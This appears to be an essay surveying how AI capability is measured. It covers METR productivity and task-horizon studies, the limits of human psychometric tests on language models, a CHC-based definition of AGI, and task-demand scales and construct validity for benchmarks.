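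METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data suggesting that AI had begun to speed developers up. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, though both margins of error included no change. The true savings were probably larger. Some programmers held back jobs they didn't want to do without AI, and others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to say how long each job took.

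If the 18% figure is accurate, those programmers went from 19% slower with AI to about 22% faster, a relative improvement of nearly 50%. The best models' horizons grew about fivefold over a similar period. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that productivity rises much more slowly than task length.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a different design, in which no one had to work without AI. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains a language model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This suggests that a better model makes people more productive. However, the pilot used only one task, which had an easily measured goal, and it doesn't show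 how much either model helped compared with working without AI.

The largest reported effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't properly check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The doubling also refers to progress on the ECI, so it depends on each point on that index representing the same amount of progress.

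AI models look less capable on ordinary office work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar case with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. Naam estimated that METR's method would give the same models 80% horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had not measured these models directly, so Naam converted their ECI scores into horizons, and part of the gap may come from that conversion.

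An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to jobs that no model could finish, for example because a password is missing. The model with a two-hour horizon has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. If 15% of jobs of every length are impossible, it has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon falls to about 5 minutes. If 19% are impossible, it falls to about 45 seconds, roughly 32 times shorter than the original. A modest share of impossible jobs could therefore produce a gap as large as the one Naam found, even if the model were just as good at the remaining work as at METR's tasks. To find out how much of the gap is real, the companies would have to give people the same jobs and count how many they could finish.

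## Whether people and machines can be placed on one scale

METR measures AI models in hours of human work, and the website Tracking AI gives them IQ scores. Such comparisons are most reliable when they stick to performance on a specific task. A grandmaster and a chess engine play the same game, so one rating scale can predict the results of their matches. According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, chess programs took roughly forty years to go from a rating of about 1300 to 2800, the level of a world champion.

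People usually expect the ability behind an IQ score to help with tasks outside the test. For the same score to mean the same thing in a person and a model, the questions have to relate to that ability in the same way for both, which is called measurement invariance. The ability also has to come with the same other abilities in both. Almost anyone with an IQ of 130 can remember a conversation from the day before, but a model with the same score may have no record of it.

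### Tests made for people

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving human tests to language models with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Test makers choose and calibrate their questions on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, that doesn't include models. A question that separates strong human reasoners from weak ones may not separate models in the same way. The trait being tested may also be a category that suits people, who have bodies and live among others, better than it suits models.

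A model can also get a human-looking score by accident. Suppose a personality questionnaire has ten statements about how outgoing someone is, half of them worded in reverse, and a model answers "agree" (4 out of 5) to all of them. Reverse scoring turns five of those answers into 2s, so the average is 3. In one large human sample, the averages for five personality traits ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's score would look typical of a person even though its answers didn't depend on what the statements said.

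Tests of ability are harder to pass by accident. A robot has no pulse to measure, but a model can really solve a new matrix puzzle. It is unclear what else we can conclude from its success.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, checked how well human questionnaires work on models. They gave 17 models three established questionnaires, on sexism, racism and moral values, and ran each five times. To measure reliability, they counted how many answers stayed the same after a small change:

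- When they reworded the statements, most models were about as consistent as a comparison group of 150 Americans.
- When they ended the prompt (the text given to the model) with a question mark instead of a colon, most models repeated at least three quarters of their answers.
- When they reversed the order of the answer options, which hardly affects people, many models became inconsistent. Only 19% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers on the sexism questionnaire stayed the same, about what random choice among five or six options would produce.

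The researchers then tested validity by checking whether scores correlated as theory and human studies would predict. Scores for sexism and racism correlated .47, and two other expected correlations were .43 and −.37. But with only 17 models, the true value of the first correlation could plausibly be anything from about 0 to .8, and the other two are even less certain. Several of the models were also different sizes of the same design, so they were not really separate test takers.

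Jung and colleagues also compared the models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour. They had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving house, and give advice on moral dilemmas. The correlations between scores and behaviour were weak or negative, whereas models with higher sexism scores should have written more sexist letters if the questionnaires worked. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and kindness, which can hurt a candidate for a managerial job. Larger models tended to get lower racism scores than smaller ones from the same family but gave more unequal housing advice.

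A likely reason is that developers train models to reject openly offensive statements, and this training may have little effect on a reference letter that never mentions sexism. The study used only one kind of behaviour for each questionnaire, and the small sample makes these correlations uncertain too. Still, a developer who relied on the questionnaires might release a biased model believing it was fair. The result matters less for ability tests, because they require a model to give correct answers rather than agree with statements about how women and men should be treated.

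Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and build new ones for it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet had given a more practical reason not to use human tests: developers can study a test, work out the solution themselves and write it into a program. He wanted AI researchers to adopt psychologists' methods without reusing their test questions.

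New tests will need the same checks, since a score can also mean different things in two models. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, the benchmark used for many of the general scores for AI, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that is 10 percentage points better than another at law and 50 points worse at chemistry will score about one point higher on these questions overall. There is no obvious reason why law should count nearly six times as much as chemistry in a measure of general ability.

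### What people have in common

Psychologists can learn a lot from a short test partly because human brains are so alike. AI Impacts calls them nearly identical compared with the brains of other animals or with other brains that could exist. Nearly everyone who takes an IQ test can see, understand speech and remember the previous day, so psychologists don't have to check for these abilities and can concentrate on those that vary more from person to person.

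Suppose we measure footballers by adding up their scores for dribbling, shooting, passing and defending, and call the total a football quotient, or FQ. Two players with the same FQ may have different strengths, but the number is a fair guide to who plays better, and it would probably help predict who is good at basketball. Suppose we then add a written exam on the rules. Among people, exam scores would probably correlate with playing ability, because those who play a lot learn the rules. GPT-4 would have done very well on the exam but could not have kicked a ball, and a trained monkey might do the reverse.

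The same reasoning applies to purely mental tasks. The mathematics and verbal sections of the SAT, an American college admission test, correlate about .72, so someone two standard deviations above average on one section should be about 1.4 above average on the other. The correlation depends on how abilities vary together in people, so it gives no basis for predicting a model's verbal score from its mathematics score. In 2023 GPT-4 could pass a lawyers' qualifying exam, but it had no lasting memory, so it could not have represented a client over several meetings. A person who passes the exam may be a poor lawyer for other reasons, but will remember having met the client before.

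People who think of intelligence as one general faculty reply that AI has its own source of generality. Developers made language models better at both law and chemistry mostly by using larger models, more training text and more computing power, rather than by adding a separate part for each subject. On this view, computation and training play the part in AI that g plays in people. Similarly, if g depends on the quality of a person's nerve cells, and all regions of the brain use the same kind of cell, g could affect many abilities even though different regions do different work.

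These two arguments are compatible. Among models of one design, more computing power raises most scores together, as the link between model size and the general factor suggests. But a model that accepts only text cannot describe a photograph, however much computing power it has. Leading models now accept images and sound as well as text, so they differ less in their basic parts than they did in 2023, and a general score is more informative. It is still risky to assume that a model has an ability because a person with the same score would have it.

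People are built alike, which explains why one human skill is evidence of another, but they can still perform very differently. AI Impacts notes that runners' bodies have nearly the same design, yet the fastest people run 100 metres about twice as fast as mediocre runners, and a mile about four times as fast.

### Defining AGI by a list of human abilities

If one score is poor evidence of the abilities it leaves out, a tester can try to test them all. Krakauer observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using the research on human testing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to use that research directly. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each, and takes its list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory.

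CHC combines Carroll's three levels of ability with an older theory by Raymond Cattell and John Horn, which separated fluid reasoning from acquired knowledge. Many modern IQ batteries follow CHC. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 of its broad abilities, including smell, touch and bodily movement, and more than 80 narrow ones beneath them. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. They chose ten broad abilities and weighted each at 10%.

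| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

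Each ability is divided into narrower ones that are scored separately. Reasoning, for example, has 4 points for finding rules, 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what other people know or believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to feedback. Hendrycks and colleagues supply descriptions and sample tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and anyone can judge whether a model can do the tasks. Without fixed questions, developers can't easily train a model for the test, but two graders may give the same model different scores.

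GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The scores do depend on the weights. If knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning counted for 20% each and the other six abilities shared the remaining 20%, GPT-5 would score 79%. If storing long-term memories counted for half and the other nine abilities shared the other half, GPT-5 would score 32%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

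"A Definition of AGI" compares a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest part. The comparison is a reason not to add up the paper's ten ability scores, since addition lets a strong ability make up for a missing one. Multiplying the scores would have given GPT-5 a zero, because one of its scores was zero. The paper concedes that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and it recommends publishing all ten scores with the total.

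A score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI, or that it outperformed 57% of people. A model earns the full 10% for mathematics by matching a well-educated adult, and gets no extra credit for far exceeding one. The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests, because a score of 100% requires mastering everything on the list, and most graduates would probably fall short of that. Giving the tasks to ordinary adults would show how far short they fall.

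A deeper difficulty with using CHC is that a model's abilities may not form the same groups as people's. Psychologists derived CHC's groups from the ways that people's test scores vary together. GPT-5, for example, earned both available points for holding text in working memory, but only one of four for images and none of two for sound. Its overall working memory score of 4 out of 10 doesn't show how much better it did with text than with images or sound.

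These scores describe models from 2025 and earlier, and newer models would almost certainly do better, at least on reasoning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, rates this one highly for building on a century of test construction and stating clearly which people it uses for comparison. It also calls on researchers to disclose the choices they made in adapting the theory to AI, such as the weight given to each ability, which even a well-supported theory of human abilities doesn't determine.

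### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think no set of weights would be right. They object to the common picture in which AI moves up a single line from narrow skills to human-level general intelligence and then to superintelligence, which exceeds people at virtually everything. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general if it works for a wider range of goals and environments. There are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to list or weigh them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, equally sensible one would give it a very different number.

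Using humans as the standard doesn't avoid this problem. People learn languages easily but struggle with abstract logic, read slowly and can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. They also can't detect electric fields in water, as some fish can. A test built around human strengths will make other kinds of mind look less able than a test built around their own strengths would.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call intelligence familiar if it resembles ours and strange if it doesn't. An intelligence can be familiar in its results, in the way it produces them, or both. AI is strange because it can combine superhuman skill with mistakes that hardly any person would make. An image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, may label thousands of photographs correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Critics have taken such errors as proof that these programs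 understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that optical illusions fool people every time, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

They conclude that neither one absurd failure nor a high IQ score shows whether an AI system has broad ability. This is good advice about single tests, but failures shouldn't be dismissed altogether, because their importance depends on the task. Miscounting the letters in a word may matter a great deal when someone wants a password checked, even if it matters little when they want a poem.

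The case against a single scale is convincing for exact scores. A claim that intelligence is growing exponentially requires more than an agreed ranking, because it compares amounts. But some comparisons can be made without deciding how much each task counts. If one system is at least as good as another at every task and better at some, it is more capable however the tasks are weighted. This was true of GPT-5 compared with GPT-4 on the ten abilities. Calling a system superintelligent, in the usual sense, is a claim of this kind, so it could make sense even if nobody could say how much more intelligent the system was. Some people who expect AI to speed up its own development also reply that their argument doesn't require a single scale, because AI only has to improve at the particular abilities that AI research requires.

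Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep outperforming AI at some things as long as AI's design differs from ours. This prediction about what engineers will manage to build doesn't follow from the argument about weights. The latest scores on easy questions show that some of AI's well-known weaknesses have been shrinking quickly.

### Who is the test taker?

When a psychologist tests Anna, the score is clearly hers. It is less clear what a researcher has tested when the same model gets different results with different prompts, tools and amounts of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC's games, for instance, depended heavily on the harness. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its automatic mode, in which software sets how long the model reasons, and noted that the model was often slow when it reasoned at length. A setting that improves its reasoning could therefore lower its score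 for speed.

People's scores also depend on effort and preparation. A bored person may do badly, and someone who has taken the test before will usually do better. But psychologists can usually say which score they want. They ask people to do their best, give everyone the same instructions, and treat boredom or secret coaching as a source of error. With a model, the user often chooses and pays for a level of effort, and a score at a low level is as genuine as one at a high level. A prompt can resemble clearer instructions, a set of notes or a worked example. But a model loses the benefit once the prompt is gone if its numerical settings haven't changed, while a person retains the effects of coaching.

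Suppose model A scores 60%, 70% and 80% with three different prompts, and model B scores 69%, 70% and 71%. Although each score varies by only about a point when the researcher repeats the test with the same prompt, the average of 70% describes B much better than A. A company that will spend weeks perfecting its prompt should prefer A. An ordinary user who types the first thing that comes to mind may do better with B. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help a criminal should look at A's 80%, since the criminal could try many prompts too.

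*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds the CHC-based definition unclear about whether a model qualifies if it succeeds only with suitable prompting. Tools raise a similar question. Hendrycks and colleagues regard an AI system's use of a search engine as a way of hiding its unreliable memory, and its use of very long prompts as a poor substitute for storing new memories. They call such workarounds "capability contortions". Testing a model without its tools helps to show what the model itself can do, much as an optician asks people to take off their glasses to test their eyes. But an employer needs to know what the whole system can do, as a driving examiner does when letting people keep their glasses on.

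Researchers also disagree about whether a model is one test taker or a whole population. Jung and colleagues treated each model as an individual. Others have told one model to play many characters and analysed the answers as if they came from a sample of people, so the result depends on which characters the researchers invented. Comparing the factor structure in people and AI requires a sample with meaningful differences between test takers, and nobody has settled what that sample should contain for AI.

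### Rating the tasks

One way to avoid some of these problems is to put the tasks on a scale first, then measure what level each test taker can handle. The ADeLe Team, whose main paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026, rates tasks on 18 scales, including attention, comprehension, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge, and the time a task would take a person. A written guide describes each level so that raters can label thousands of questions consistently.

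A question might need little specialised knowledge but a lot of logical reasoning. Researchers can record which questions a model gets right at each level of demand and use the results to build a profile of the demands it can meet. They then compare that profile with the demands of a new question to predict whether the model will answer it correctly.

The team tested this on 15 models from three families, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. They measured how often the ADeLe method predicted a higher chance of success for a question that a model got right than for one it got wrong. Guessing would do this half the time. For new questions from tasks used to build the profiles, the method did it 78% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. For new tasks, the range was 73% to 85%. The small drop is encouraging, because success on familiar kinds of questions is much easier to predict. But this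 measures only whether the method puts questions in the right order. A method could order every pair correctly and still predict a 90% chance of success on questions that the model answers correctly half the time.

The team also used the scales to compare the abilities that the makers of 14 benchmarks claimed to test with those the questions actually tested. The best match was 40%, for a science benchmark, and nine benchmarks scored zero. The standard is strict, since a test that measures its claimed ability plus four others gets only 20%. Even so, the results are a good reason not to rely on a benchmark's name to tell what it measures.

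Factor analysis finds only abilities on which test takers differ. If every model in a sample can read English, or if none has a long-term memory, that ability will not appear as a factor. The team therefore argues that researchers should choose the abilities in advance. A fixed scale also avoids a weakness of the ECI, on which a model's score can change when researchers add new models and benchmarks. Several task demands together predict success better than any single one, including the human working time that METR uses.

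The team has an interest in promoting its own method, and its 15 models are now old. It has called for a new version of the scales for more powerful models and agents. It also found that the exact list of abilities matters less than checking whether the list predicts results, which supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view that no single list is correct.

Researchers could in principle use the same scales for people, but all the test takers in this study were language models. To find out whether a level means the same thing for both, researchers would have to build profiles for people too and check whether a person and a model with matching profiles succeed on the same new tasks. They might not, because raters judge how demanding a task is in human terms. Counting the letters in a word looks easy to a person, but it was hard for models that received the word in pieces larger than single letters.

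### Testing the links between abilities

A capability profile still needs evidence that its labels are right. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, returns to Cronbach and Meehl's idea that an ability gets its meaning from its links with other abilities and with behaviour. Borsboom's rival view is that the ability must exist inside the test taker and cause the scores, which Freiesleben thinks is too strict a requirement for now. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but have not convincingly found one for general reasoning.

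A third view, from the psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, focuses on whether the evidence justifies a particular use of a score. Freiesleben finds it less helpful here because it offers little guidance on what "reasoning" means.

Freiesleben's procedure for testing a reasoning benchmark has four steps:

1. Write down what reasoning consists of and how it should relate to other abilities. CHC is a sensible starting point. It includes narrow skills such as continuing a number sequence, and predicts that people who reason well will also tend to have good working memories.
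2. Build a benchmark for each narrow skill. Check that the questions are representative, that they are absent from the training data, and that two separate benchmarks for the same skill agree.
3. Combine these into a reasoning score and compare it with scores for other abilities across many models. It should correlate with working memory, but hardly at all with abilities that the theory treats as separate, such as emotional intelligence.
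4. If the results don't fit, revise the benchmarks or the theory.

The last step is the hardest, because researchers can't tell from the correlations whether the benchmarks are wrong or the assumption about how abilities relate is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since AI researchers have only recently begun to validate them carefully. This is reasonable, but a researcher who always blames the benchmarks will never discover that abilities relate differently in machines than in people.

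The study by Jung and colleagues shows why the links need to include behaviour. Scores on the three questionnaires correlated roughly as theory predicts, but they did not predict how the models behaved. The correlations alone might have suggested that the questionnaires worked.

Freiesleben thinks a model with very high reasoning and very low working memory conflicts with the theory. A single such model is weak evidence against it, since a positive correlation across many models allows for exceptions. The correlation also depends on which models the researcher includes, so a fair test would compare models of similar age and size. Researchers can at least run dozens of benchmarks on the same models, whereas few people would take that many tests.

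Starting from a human theory keeps the word "reasoning" close to its everyday meaning. Someone who hears that a model reasons well will expect it to keep track of a long argument, because people who reason well usually can. If reasoning turned out to be linked to different abilities in models, a benchmark might still predict which model will solve a logic problem, but its users would have to relearn what else to expect from a high score.
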